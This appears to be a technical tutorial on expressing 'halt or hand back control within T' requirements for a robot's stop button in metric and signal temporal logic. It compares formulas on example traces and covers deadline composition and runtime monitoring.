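# Stating "halt or return control within T" in metric and signal temporal logic

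## What does it mean to put a deadline on halting or handing back control?

Metric temporal logic (MTL) and signal temporal logic (STL) are formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. Their formulas can contain amounts of time, such as "within 10 seconds", and are exact enough for a program to check a recorded run of a system against them. They can express the requirement that when someone asks an automated system to stop, it must either halt or hand control back to a person within a fixed time T. The *request* is the event that starts the deadline, such as a press on a warehouse robot's stop button or the demand that an automated car's driver take over. The *handback* is the transfer of control from the system to the person.

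The English requirement leaves open whether a robot has halted if it stops for one second and then drives on, or if it creeps along too slowly for anyone to notice. It also leaves open whether control has been returned if a person holds it for a moment and then loses it. Whoever writes the requirement as a formula must settle the questions of order and timing, and must also decide which measurements or logged events make "halted" true. This last step is called *grounding*, and the logic doesn't help with it.

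### Traces, atoms and the order of events

A formula is true or false on a *trace*, the record of one run of a system over time. *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties* (Ničković, 2008) treats a trace as a function w that gives the system's state, w[t], at each time t. The times may be the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, as in a digital circuit that works in clock cycles, or all the non-negative real numbers. Each formula defines the set of traces on which it is true. To check a recorded run, we test whether its trace is in that set. Proving a system correct is far harder, since it means showing that every trace the system can produce is in the set. One of Ničković's examples of checking is the business rule "every request is treated within a week", which a company can test by going through the transaction logs in its database.

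The smallest formulas are *atoms*, basic statements that are true or false at each moment of a trace: "a stop request arrives", "speed is at most 0.05 m/s". Larger formulas join them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), where φ → ψ counts as true whenever φ is false or ψ is true. Temporal logic adds operators that relate the present moment to later ones:

- G φ, "always φ": φ holds now and at every later moment.
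- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds now or at some later moment.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.

These operators and one for "at the next step" give us *linear temporal logic* (LTL), the standard logic for the order of events along a single run. In LTL an engineer can write G(request → F halted), which means that whenever a request arrives, the robot halts at that moment or later.

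Requiring the robot to halt "later" sets no time limit. The robot might halt 8 seconds after the request on one trace and 8 hours after it on another, yet both traces can have the same sequence of states: moving with a request, moving, halted. If they do, no LTL formula can distinguish them, because the sequence doesn't record how long each state lasted. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) explains that untimed logics can relate events by their order but not by how far apart they are.

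One workaround is to count steps. If X means "at the next step" and the log holds exactly one state per second, then "halted within 10 seconds" becomes halted ∨ X halted ∨ XX halted, and so on up to ten X's. Ničković describes the fragment of LTL that has "next" as its only future operator and notes that it is more useful than it looks, since abbreviations can replace the long chains of X's. But the formula depends on the logging rate. At ten states per second, the same deadline needs up to a hundred X's. In a log that gains an entry only when something happens, ten steps may cover ten milliseconds or a week.

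### Metric temporal logic

Ron Koymans introduced MTL in 1990, keeping the operators of LTL and attaching a time interval to each. In *Towards a Theory of Time-Bounded Verification*, Ouaknine and Worrell call it one of the earliest and most successful real-time extensions of temporal logic. They give the example F_[3,4] φ, which is true now if φ holds at some moment between 3 and 4 time units from now. LTL is the special case of MTL in which every interval is [0, ∞), so an operator without a subscript, like the G in the formula above, means what it does in LTL.

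The grammar is short. With p for any atom and I for any interval of non-negative numbers, the formulas of MTL are

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

The line defines a formula as "true", an atom, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by a timed until. "Or" and "if … then" are defined from "not" and "and" as usual. Bouyer and colleagues also include a timed "since", the past-time counterpart of until, but it isn't needed for a deadline that runs forward from a request.

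All the work with time happens in the until. Write (w, t) ⊨ φ for "φ is true on trace w at moment t". Then (w, t) ⊨ φ₁ U_I φ₂ if and only if there is a moment t′, no earlier than t, such that

- the delay t′ − t lies in I,
- (w, t′) ⊨ φ₂, and
- (w, t″) ⊨ φ₁ for every moment t″ strictly between t and t′.

When I is [0, T], this is the *bounded until*. Suppose a robot must halt within 10 seconds, and its warning light must stay on until the robot halts. The formula is light U_[0,10] halted. If the robot halts after 8 seconds and the light has stayed on throughout, t′ = t + 8 meets all three conditions. If the light goes off for an instant at 5 seconds, the formula is false even though the robot halts in time, because t′ = t + 8 and every later choice fail the third condition, and every earlier choice fails the second.

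"Eventually" and "always" with time bounds need no truth conditions of their own, since both follow from the until:

F_I φ = true U_I φ

G_I φ = ¬F_I ¬φ

In the first line, φ₁ is "true", which holds at every moment, so the third condition is always met and can be dropped. The formula then requires only that φ hold at some moment whose distance from now lies in I. In the second line, φ fails at no moment in the window, so it holds throughout. F_[0,10] halted is therefore true if "halted" holds at even one moment in the window, while G_[0,10] halted requires it to hold at every moment.

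Definitions differ on whether the present moment, t, counts. Bouyer and colleagues, like Ouaknine and Worrell, require t′ to come strictly after t. Bouyer and colleagues call this an arbitrary choice that makes the logic slightly more expressive. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, allow t′ = t when the interval contains 0, and the condition above follows them. A robot that is already standing still when the request arrives therefore meets the deadline immediately. A halt at exactly 10 seconds meets the deadline if the interval is [0, 10], but not if it is [0, 10).

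Maler and Ničković also prove that a timed until can be rewritten using an until with no time bound and timed "always" and "eventually" operators. A program that checks traces therefore needs no special procedure for the timed until. The rewritten form also separates what must happen by the deadline from what must remain true in the meantime.

In *Real-time Logics* (1990), Alur and Henzinger combined the state sequences of LTL with a theory of time, using a function that assigns each state a time no earlier than the previous state's. With Tomás Feder they later defined *metric interval temporal logic* (MITL), which is MTL without intervals that consist of a single point. F_[10,10] halted, "halted exactly 10 seconds from now", is therefore an MTL formula but not an MITL formula. Ouaknine and Worrell report that no algorithm can decide in general whether every trace of a system model satisfies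 a given MTL formula, but that such algorithms exist for MITL, although they need a lot of memory. An ordinary deadline such as "within 10 seconds" can be written in MITL, because its interval, [0, 10], is longer than a single point.

### Signal temporal logic

MTL formulas are built from atoms that are already true or false, but a robot's sensors produce numbers. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) defined STL by taking a part of MITL with bounded intervals and adding a fixed mapping from continuous quantities to true-or-false atoms.

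In the fuller version that Maler and Ničković later set out, a trace carries true-or-false variables and real-valued signals side by side. The atoms α and formulas φ are

α ::= p | x ∘ c

φ ::= α | ¬φ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

where x is a signal, c is a constant, and ∘ stands for one of <, ≤, =, ≥ and >. (They again include "since".) Only one truth condition is new: (w, t) ⊨ x ∘ c if and only if the value of x at time t stands in the relation ∘ to c. The conditions for "not", "or" and the timed until stay as in MTL, and F_I and G_I follow as before. Ničković's thesis allows more on the left of the inequality, including functions of several signals. The robot example needs some of this freedom if its sensor reports velocity with a sign. A robot reversing at 2 m/s has a velocity of −2 m/s, which is certainly at most 0.05, so the atom has to be about the absolute value.

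Maler and Ničković's own first example comes from circuit design and has a deadline in it. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger switches on, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300:

G(|x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → F_[0,600] G_[0,300](|x| < 1)))

The arrow in ↑trigger marks the moment the trigger changes from false to true. Without it, a new deadline would start at every moment the trigger stayed true. Read from the outside in, the nested operators mean that at some moment in the next 600 units, a 300-unit stretch begins during which |x| stays below 1.

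Turning numbers into truth values discards information. Each inequality in an STL formula, evaluated on the signals at every moment, yields a record of when it is true and when it is false. Ničković states explicitly that if two traces yield the same records, every STL formula built from those inequalities has the same truth value on both. If "speed ≤ 0.05" is the only atom about motion, a robot at 0.04 m/s is indistinguishable from one at rest, and a robot at 0.06 m/s is indistinguishable from one at full speed.

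### A robot with ten seconds to stop

A mobile robot is travelling at 2 m/s when a stop request arrives at time 0. The deadline T is 10 seconds. The trace records the request, the robot's speed, and an authority flag that shows who is in control. Three atoms suffice:

- *request* is true at the moment the stop request arrives, here only at time 0.
- *halted* is true when the speed is at most 0.05 m/s.
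- *returned* is true when the authority flag reads "person".

The requirement is then

G(request → F_[0,10](halted ∨ returned))

This is an instance of *bounded response*, the pattern in which a response follows every request within a fixed time. Bouyer and colleagues open their survey with a formula of the same form, G(problem → F_≤5min repair), which requires a repair within five minutes of any problem. To write the robot formula in STL, we only need to replace *halted* with the inequality "speed ≤ 0.05".

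G means "at every moment of the trace", and "request →" means "if a stop request arrives at that moment". F_[0,10] means "then at some moment from that one up to and including 10 seconds later", and the rest of the bracket means "the speed is at most 0.05 m/s or the authority flag reads 'person'". The formula needs G because requests can recur. A second request at 5 seconds would open its own window, from 5 to 15 seconds, and a single halt at 8 seconds would satisfy both requests. At moments without a request, the "if" part is false and the implication is true, so a trace with no stop requests satisfies the formula trivially.

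Five traces will serve as test cases. In each, the request arrives at 0 seconds, and "stops" means that the speed falls to 0.05 m/s or less. The flag is "person" only during the second given in trace D.

| Trace | What happens | Truth value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | The robot stops at 8 s and stays stopped. | True |
| B | The robot stops at 8 s and moves off again at 9 s. | True |
| C | The robot is still slowing, at 0.30 m/s, at 10 s and stops at 12 s. | False |
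| D | The robot never stops. A person holds authority only from 6 s to 7 s. | True |
| E | The robot stops at 8 s and stays stopped, but enters a forbidden zone at 5 s. | True |

The request is true only at time 0, so by the truth conditions each verdict depends on whether *halted* or *returned* is true at some moment from 0 to 10 seconds. At least one of them is true at 8 s on A, B and E, and at every moment between 6 s and 7 s on D. On C, neither is true at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds.

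Few people who had pressed the button would be happy with B, D or E. The formula is true on these traces because F only requires its condition to hold at one moment by the deadline, and it doesn't constrain the moments before or after. Other formulas built from the same operators do constrain them. Trace C fails narrowly, two seconds late and 0.25 m/s too fast at the deadline, but the formula is false on it just as it is on a trace where the robot continues at 2 m/s and nobody takes over.

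## Which formula says "within T"?

"Stop within 10 seconds" can be written as any of the six formulas below, and for any two of them, some run of the robot satisfies one but not the other. The atom *safe* is true while the robot is outside the forbidden zone. The robot must stay halted for a time H, here 5 seconds. T is the same for every request, and a deadline that varies with the request needs additional constructs.

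- (a) Plain deadline: G(request → F_[0,10] halted). The robot is halted at some moment in the 10 seconds after the request.
- (b) Safe until halted: G(request → (safe U_[0,10] halted)). The robot also stays out of the forbidden zone until that moment.
- (c) Halt and hold: G(request → F_[0,10] G_[0,5] halted). A stretch of 5 seconds, halted throughout, starts within 10 seconds of the request.
- (d) Halt or return: G(request → F_[0,10](halted ∨ returned)). This is the formula from the previous section.
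- (e) Halted at the deadline: G(request → F_[10,10] halted). The robot is halted exactly 10 seconds after the request.
- (f) Staged: G(request → (F_[0,5] returned ∨ F_[0,10] halted)). A person has control within 5 seconds, or the robot is halted within 10.

Catalogues of ready-made specifications list the plain deadline (a) as a standard pattern. Vogel, Carwehl and colleagues (2022), in *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time System Verification with UPPAAL*, give it as an English sentence with blanks: if P has occurred, then in response S eventually holds within a given number of milliseconds. They apply it to a body sensor network that must detect an emergency within 250 ms of a high-risk reading. Abid, Dal Zilio and Le Botlan (2013), in *Real-Time Specification Patterns and Tools*, checked 22 requirements for an avionics protocol. Only four had time limits, all of them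 deadlines of this kind.

The hold formula (c) is also in use. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) collected 130 STL formulas from papers and industrial documents to train a translator from English. Two of its examples concern halting and could be mistaken on a quick read for the same requirement with different numbers. The first is a plain deadline: whenever an operating command switches to "passive", the speed must be 0 at some moment in the next 500 time units. The second requires that whenever the signal V_Mot becomes 0, a stretch of at least 20 time units with the speed at 0 must start within 100 time units.

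### The formulas on five traces

The table shows how (a) to (e) evaluate on the five traces from the previous section. Only trace E enters the forbidden zone, and on trace B the robot keeps moving after 9 s.

| Formula | A: stops at 8 s for good | B: stops at 8 s, moves off at 9 s | C: stops at 12 s | D: never stops, person in control from 6 to 7 s | E: in forbidden zone at 5 s, stops at 8 s for good |
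|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Plain deadline | True | True | False | False | True |
| (b) Safe until halted | True | True | False | False | False |
| (c) Halt and hold, H = 5 s | True | False | False | False | True |
| (d) Halt or return | True | True | False | True | True |
| (e) Halted at the deadline | True | False | False | False | True |

In trace B, the robot is halted from 8 s to 9 s and then moves again. This satisfies the formulas that require a halt at any one moment within the deadline, including the plain deadline formula, but violates the other two. The hold formula requires the robot to stay halted for five seconds, and it does so for only one. The punctual formula (e) requires the robot to be halted at exactly 10 s, when it is moving.

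On trace E, only the until formula (b) is false, because the excursion at 5 s comes before the earliest halted moment, at 8 s.

Trace D satisfies only the halt-or-return formula, and it does so through one second of human authority.

Formulas (b), (c) and (e) each imply the plain deadline, which in turn implies halt-or-return. Although (c) and (e) have the same row in the table, neither implies the other. A robot that stops at 2 s and drives off at 8 s holds for more than 5 seconds but is moving at the deadline. One that stops at 9 s and drives off at 12 s is halted at the deadline but holds for only 3 seconds. If H is at least as long as T, the hold formula does imply the punctual one, because a hold that starts no later than T and lasts at least T must cover the deadline.

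The phrase "halted exactly at T" has a second reading, on which the robot must *come to rest* at exactly 10 s. Trace A satisfies (e) because the robot stopped at 8 s and is still at rest two seconds later. For the second reading we would write F_[10,10] ↑halted, where the arrow marks the change from moving to halted, and trace A would violate it. Hardly anyone wants that from a stop button. (Punctual intervals also make proofs harder.)

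To exclude B, C, D and E together, we can put the hold inside the until:

G(request → (safe U_[0,10] G_[0,5] halted))

Of the five traces, only A satisfies this.

Going through traces is slow, but people who only read STL formulas often misjudge them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 adults STL specifications for a team of agents in a game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that met each specification would win. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about a third for guessing among the three possible answers. On specifications that allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Rewriting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no detectable difference, and participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

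The game was harder than reading a single deadline, and only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, so the 45% doesn't carry over to engineers reading formula (a). Their most common mistake is still relevant, because they overlooked bad runs that a formula allowed. Someone who approves the plain deadline without thinking of trace B makes the same mistake. Tools won't catch it either. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, points out that a checker applies whatever property the user wrote.

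### Staying halted

The hold formula contains two durations, and English sentences tend to conflate them. "The robot shall stop for 5 seconds within 10 seconds" could mean that the 5-second halt must start within 10 seconds or that it must be complete by then. Formula (c) expresses the first reading, so a halt from 10 s to 15 s satisfies it. Under the second reading, the halt must start by 5 s, so the formula becomes F_[0,5] G_[0,5] halted. In *RCM*, Zaki-Ismail, Osama and colleagues (2020) propose a form for breaking requirements into parts before writing a formula, with separate slots for the time allowed before an action and the length of the action.

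One of their sample requirements concerns windscreen wipers, which must start within 30 seconds once it has rained for a minute, and run until the rain sensor reads "off". The end of the action is an event, with no fixed H. A stop button usually works like this too, since the robot should stay put until someone releases it, whether that takes five seconds or an hour. The ordinary until won't quite do, because it requires the release to happen eventually. Abid and colleagues use a weak until, written W, which drops that requirement. With it the formula is

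G(request → F_[0,10](halted W release))

If nobody ever releases the robot, it must stay halted for the rest of the trace. If somebody presses "release" at 4 s, while the robot is still slowing down, the formula is true whatever the robot does afterwards, as though the person had withdrawn the request. A designer who doesn't want that needs a stronger formula.

There is also the question of which halt counts. Suppose that the robot stops at 3 s, rolls forward at 4 s, and stops for good at 8 s. The hold formula is true, because the second halt starts in time and lasts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare this shape with a stricter one, which for the robot reads

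G(request → (¬halted U_[0,10] G_[0,5) halted))

Now the robot must be moving until the lasting halt begins, so only the first halt can count, and the false start at 3 s makes the formula false. Chen and colleagues wanted this because they measure how quickly a system recovers and how long the recovery lasts, and with several recoveries in one trace it would be unclear which to measure. For a stop button, the stricter formula is the right one if a restart could crush someone who has stepped forward, but the hold formula is enough if the robot is merely jerky.

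The interval [0,5) has a round bracket because the robot must be halted for 5 seconds but may already be moving at the instant the 5 seconds are up. With [0,5], a robot that stops at 8 s and moves off at exactly 13 s fails.

Persistence can repair the halt-or-return formula as well, though the obvious repair is too strict. Take F_[0,10](G_[0,5] halted ∨ G_[0,5] returned), which requires five seconds of one or five seconds of the other. Suppose that the robot stops at 8 s, and at 11 s a person takes control and drives it away. The halt lasted only three seconds and the person took over after the deadline, so the formula is false on what looks like exemplary behaviour. Moving the "or" inside solves this:

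G(request → F_[0,10] G_[0,5](halted ∨ returned))

From 8 s on, the robot is always either halted or under a person's control, so this formula is true on that run. It is false on traces B and D, where the robot soon moves again with nobody in control.

If the robot must be halted and under a person's control at the same time, the formula has to contain F_[0,10](halted ∧ returned). Two separate deadlines, F_[0,10] halted ∧ F_[0,10] returned, are too weak. The robot could meet both by being halted from 3 s to 4 s and under a person's control from 6 s to 7 s, without ever being in both states at once.

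### Returned within 5 seconds, or halted within 10

The staged formula (f) gives the person less time than the robot. Its general form is

G(request → (F_[0,T1] returned ∨ F_[0,T2] halted))

and the example sets T1 = 5 s and T2 = 10 s. We can also read it as "if nobody has control within 5 seconds, the robot must be halted within 10". One vehicle regulation has a rule of this staged kind. *Modeling and Analyzing Adaptive User-Centric Systems in Real-Time Maude* (2010) treats a similar shape, a choice among several eventualities with a bound on each, as a class of formula in its own right and names it "generalized time-bounded response".

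On traces A, B and E the robot is halted at 8 s, so the second half of the staged formula is true. On trace C both halves are false. On trace D a person takes control at 6 s, which is in time for the halt-or-return formula but one second too late for T1. The robot also never halts on D, so the staged formula is false.

If T1 and T2 were equal, the staged formula would be equivalent to the halt-or-return formula, because "returned within 10 seconds or halted within 10 seconds" means the same as "returned or halted, within 10 seconds". The two formulas differ only in how they treat handbacks after T1.

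It isn't obvious that those should count as failures. Suppose that nobody responds by 5 s, the robot starts to brake, and at 7 s a person takes the controls and steers it somewhere better. Under (f) the robot must still be halted by 10 s. A designer might want to allow the late handback and write

F_[0,5] returned ∨ F_[0,10](halted ∨ returned)

But any run with a handback by 5 s already satisfies the second half. The 5 has no effect, and the formula is once more halt-or-return. To allow late handbacks and keep T1, the designer has to attach T1 to something else, such as the start of braking:

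F_[0,5] returned ∨ (F_[0,6] braking ∧ F_[0,10](halted ∨ returned))

Here braking must have started by 6 s unless a person took over by 5 s, and a handback at 7 s is acceptable.

Does the staged formula forbid the robot to halt early, before the person has had the full 5 seconds? It doesn't. A robot that stops at 2 s without waiting for anyone satisfies F_[0,10] halted. Raising the lower end of the interval doesn't forbid it either, although the pattern catalogues offer windows of the form [5, 10]. F_[5,10] halted requires the robot to be halted at some moment between 5 s and 10 s, and a robot that stopped at 2 s and stayed stopped is halted at 5 s. What we need is a condition on the *first* halt, and Abid and colleagues have a pattern for it, "leads to first". For the robot it gives

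G(request → (F_[0,5] returned ∨ (¬halted U_[5,10] halted)))

If nobody takes over by 5 s, the robot must keep moving and then halt between 5 s and 10 s. A halt at 2 s makes this false. Upper and lower limits on timing are separate requirements, and *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications* (Lepri, Ölveczky and Ábrahám, 2010) likewise treats bounded response and minimum separation as two classes of property.

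### Edges of the window and repeated requests

The choice between [0,10] and [0,10) matters only for a halt at exactly 10 s. Few halts will fall on that instant in a continuous speed signal. But a log that rounds times to whole seconds records every halt between 9.5 s and 10.5 s as 10 s, so the choice of interval determines whether all of those halts meet the deadline.

The bracket at the lower end of the interval matters when the robot is already stationary as the request arrives. If *halted* is a state, [0,10] and (0,10] give the same result, because a robot at rest at 0 s will normally still be at rest an instant later. If *halted* is an event in a log, such as the entry "robot stopped", the stationary robot logs no new entry because it stopped earlier, so the formula is false although the robot did nothing wrong. The response pattern in *On Implementing Real-time Specification Patterns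 Using Observers* (Backes, Whalen and colleagues, 2016) requires the response to come strictly after the trigger, and the interval ]0,4] in the patterns of Abid and colleagues also excludes a simultaneous response. A robot that was already parked would fail under either convention.

With a state, the danger is the opposite one. A robot that has paused at a junction when someone presses the button, and drives on a moment later, satisfies the plain deadline (a), since it was halted at 0 s. It even satisfies the hold formula if the pause lasts another 5 seconds. We can close this gap by tying the hold to the deadline:

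G(request → G_[10,15] halted)

The robot must now be halted throughout the five seconds that follow the deadline, whatever it did before.

The definition of until used here doesn't require *safe* to hold at the moment of the request, although Chen and colleagues' definition does. Neither requires it at the moment of the halt, which is a problem in a log with one entry per second. If the robot is moving outside the forbidden zone at 7 s and standing inside it at 8 s, formula (b) is true. Writing safe U_[0,10](safe ∧ halted) fixes this.

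If *request* stays true while someone holds the button down, every moment of holding starts a new 10-second window. Suppose that on trace B the person holds it until 20 s. The robot moves off at 9 s while the request is still true, and no halt follows by 19 s, so the plain deadline is false, although it was true with a short press. He et al. found both kinds of trigger in the formulas they collected. In one formula, the deadline starts only when the command to go "passive" switches on. Another, about a satellite's control mode, applies at every moment the mode is active. Someone copying a formula from one project to another has to check which kind of trigger it uses.

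The G in every formula above covers repeated requests, but some tools check less. Backes and colleagues report that one published method for checking timed patterns examines only the first trigger in a trace. Under that method, a robot that obeys a request at 0 s and ignores one at 60 s would pass. Their remedy is an *observer*, a small component that runs alongside the model of the system. The observer picks one request, starts a timer and signals an error if the timer runs past the deadline. The verification program tries every request the observer could pick, so it finds a missed deadline after any of them.

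For the plain deadline, overlapping requests in a single recording can be tracked by remembering only the oldest open request, because it has the earliest deadline and one halt answers every open request. This doesn't work when the window starts later than the request. With the window [5,10] and requests at 0 s and 4 s, a brief halt at 6 s answers the first request but is too early for the second, whose window runs from 9 s to 14 s. None of the six formulas can require a separate response to each request, such as its own confirmation message.

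### Adding deadlines together

A robot doesn't respond to a stop request in one step. It detects the request, decides to brake, and brakes, and often different teams build the parts. Their deadlines combine by a simple rule, which *Bounded Response*, a description of the pattern with its theorems, lists as transitivity. If

G(φ₁ → F_[0,T1] φ₂) and G(φ₂ → F_[0,T2] φ₃)

are both true on a trace, then so is

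G(φ₁ → F_[0,T1+T2] φ₃)

To prove this, suppose φ₁ holds at time t. By the first formula, φ₂ holds at some time t′ no later than t + T1. The second formula begins with G, so it also applies at t′. Therefore φ₃ holds at some time no later than t′ + T2, which is no later than t + T1 + T2.

Say that the robot's detector has 0.5 s, its planner 1 s and its brakes 4 s:

- G(request → F_[0,0.5] detected)
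- G(detected → F_[0,1] brake)
- G(brake → F_[0,4] halted)

Applying the rule twice gives G(request → F_[0,5.5] halted). This implies the plain 10-second deadline with 4.5 s to spare, since a halt within 5.5 s is also a halt within 10 s. Slowing from 2 m/s to 0.05 m/s in 4 s takes a modest average deceleration of about 0.5 m/s².

In trace A, the robot stops at 8 s, which meets the 10-second deadline. If all three parts had kept to their budgets, it would have stopped by 5.5 s, so at least one was late. Checking only the overall deadline would never show this, and a team that relied on that check might not discover the slow part until a second one also slowed down.

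The rule works only if each formula ends with the same atom that the next one starts with. If the planner's formula ends with "planner sends brake command" and the brakes' formula starts with "brakes receive brake command", neither deadline covers the time the message spends in transit. The chain also breaks if one formula ends with a state and the next starts with a change. For example, if the brakes' formula starts from ↑brake, the moment the command switches on, and the command was already on when the request came, then the planner's formula is true but the brakes' deadline never starts.

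A hold is easy to include because only the last part needs it. If the brakes satisfy G(brake → F_[0,4] G_[0,5] halted), the whole robot satisfies the hold formula with a deadline of 5.5 s. Safety along the way takes more care. Even if each part guarantees *safe* until it has finished, under the definition of until used here *safe* does not have to hold at the joins, which are the moments of detection and of the brake command. Chen and colleagues' definition avoids this gap because each until covers its own starting moment.

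The same sum limits the staged formula. Suppose the robot waits the full T1 = 5 s for a person before it starts to stop, and takes as long to notice the lack of a response as it does to notice a request. Its parts then guarantee a halt within 5.5 s of the end of the wait, or 10.5 s after the original request, which is half a second too late for T2 = 10 s. To meet the staged deadline with these parts, the designer must cut the person's time to 4.5 s or save half a second elsewhere.

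## When is it known that a deadline has been missed?

The plain deadline formula, G(request → F_[0,10] halted), is false when evaluated over the whole of trace C, where the robot stops two seconds late. Someone watching at 6 s has seen only the first six seconds and cannot tell from the formula whether the robot will stop at 8 s, at 12 s or never.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* is a requirement whose violations always show in a finite stretch of trace. "The robot never enters the forbidden zone" is a safety property. On trace E, the robot enters the zone at 5 s, and nothing it does afterwards can undo that. A *liveness property* is a requirement that every finite stretch of trace can be extended to satisfy, so no finite stretch can show a violation. "The robot eventually halts" is a liveness property, because a robot that has driven for a year may still halt in the next minute.

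"The robot halts within 10 seconds" is a safety property, provided that time keeps advancing. Once the robot has moved throughout the 10 seconds, halting later cannot satisfy it.

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) determines which MTL formulas a program can confirm or refute from a finite stretch of trace. The program can confirm F halted by seeing a halt, but can never refute it. It can confirm or refute F_[0,10] halted, depending on the trace. It can do neither for G(request → F halted), since a missing halt may still come and a future request may go unanswered. One missed request refutes the plain deadline formula, but no finite trace can confirm it, because the robot may miss the next request.

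They also give a syntactic test. When a formula is written with "not", "and" and until, every violation shows in finite time if each until without a finite time bound is under an odd number of negations. All six formulas of the previous section pass, because their only unbounded until comes from the G, and G φ is ¬(true U ¬φ).

The test also applies to the requirement that a robot stay halted until someone releases it. With the weak until, F_[0,10](halted W release), the count is odd, and a violation can be detected when the robot drives off unreleased after the deadline. With the ordinary until, the count is even. A robot that halts at 8 s and is never released violates the formula, but no finite recording can show the violation.

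### Runs that never reach T

The deadline is no longer a safety property if a log can have infinitely many entries before the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 10 s, the entries come at 5 s, 7.5 s, 8.75 s and so on, each halving the time left, and the robot is moving at every entry. The robot never halts on this run, so F_[0,10] halted is false. But after any finite number of entries there is still time to halt, so no finite part of the log is enough to establish the violation.

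A *Zeno run* is an infinite run whose delays add up to a finite total. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) credits the term to Abadi and Lamport and notes that no physical system behaves this way. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2019) excludes Zeno runs by definition. Amara and colleagues exclude them by assuming *time divergence*, meaning that time eventually passes every bound.

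Real robots can't produce Zeno runs, but models of them can, for instance if a modelled controller keeps repeating a command and halves the wait each time. *Coarse abstractions make Zeno behaviours difficult to detect* (2011) reports that deciding whether a timed automaton (a state machine with clocks) has a Zeno run is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every model.

Whether a monitor takes into account that time diverges can also affect when it reports a violation. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that produces events forever and the property "nothing should be observed after an hour". If time diverges, the system must violate this property, and a monitor that takes divergence into account reports the violation at once. A monitor that doesn't will report "unknown" until it sees an event after the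 hour.

### Three verdicts

At each moment, a monitor gives one of three verdicts:

- *satisfied*, if every continuation of the trace so far satisfies the formula
- *violated*, if no continuation does
- *undecided*, in all other cases

The first two verdicts are final. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that no further observation can change them. It calls a stretch of trace "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a final verdict. For G(request → F halted), every stretch is ugly, so a monitor would output "undecided" forever.

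For a single request at 0 s, the verdicts on the robot's speed signal can come at these times:

| Requirement after the request | Earliest "satisfied" | Earliest "violated" | Final verdict no later than |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) F_[0,10] halted | 0 s, if already stationary | 10 s | 10 s |
| (b) safe U_[0,10] halted | 0 s, if already stationary | On entering the zone | 10 s |
| (c) F_[0,10] G_[0,5] halted | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s |
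| (e) F_[10,10] halted | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |

Trace E violates the until formula (b) at 5 s, halfway to the deadline. Trace A satisfies the hold formula (c) only at 13 s, when the robot has stood still for five seconds. With the G restored, the formulas can't be judged satisfied unless the requirement covers only a limited period. If it covers requests in the first 100 s, the final verdict comes by 110 s.

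In an event log, the "violated" verdict comes slightly later. Grosen and colleagues give an example with a request at time 20 and a deadline 30 time units after it. Their monitor is undecided up to and including time 50, because a response could still arrive at exactly 50, and reports a violation at any later time.

The monitor also has to track time. If the robot ignores a request and logs nothing for an hour, a monitor that runs only when a new entry arrives won't report the miss until the hour is over. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, give their monitor the current time as well as the events, so it can reach a final verdict even when no events arrive. While the verdict is undecided, the monitor also reports the shortest wait before a final verdict is possible. With a 10-second deadline, that wait is 4 seconds when a request has gone unanswered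 for 6.

### Logs that end too soon

A test log runs for 100 s, a request arrives at 95 s, and the robot is still moving when the log ends. With T = 10 s the deadline is at 105 s, so the robot has neither met nor missed it.

Some tools nevertheless return "true" or "false". Grosen and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper that offline checking assumes the system has terminated, so the end of the log is the end of the run. The log contains no halt after 95 s, so under that assumption the request's deadline counts as missed. A tool that reports only proven violations would pass the same log.

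It is better to count requests as met, missed or pending. *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2014) defines the *horizon* of a formula as the number of future samples needed to determine its current value. With one sample per second, the horizon is 10 for the plain deadline and 15 for the hold formula, because nested intervals add up. In the 100 s log, only requests up to 90 s (85 s for the hold formula) are sure to be classed as met or missed. Testers can avoid pending requests by recording for one more horizon after the last request. They shouldn't discard pending requests, since a log may have ended early because the robot hit something and lost power.

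### More than a verdict

A monitor can return "undecided" both for a robot that is braking hard and for one that hasn't reacted. STL monitors can give more information with a robustness score, which measures how far the signal values could change before the verdict changes. While the trace is incomplete, the monitor computes an interval that contains every score the finished trace could have.

For F_[0,10](speed ≤ 0.05), the score is the highest value that 0.05 − speed reaches in the window. Suppose speeds lie between 0 and 2 m/s. When the request arrives with the robot at 2 m/s, the interval of possible scores is [−1.95, 0.05]. If the robot has slowed to 1 m/s by 6 s, the interval is [−0.95, 0.05]. On trace C, where the speed at 10 s is 0.30 m/s, the interval shrinks to the single value −0.25 at the deadline. The lower end rises as the robot slows, but the upper end stays at 0.05 until 10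 s because the calculation allows the speed to drop to zero instantly, so the upper end gives no warning of a missed deadline.

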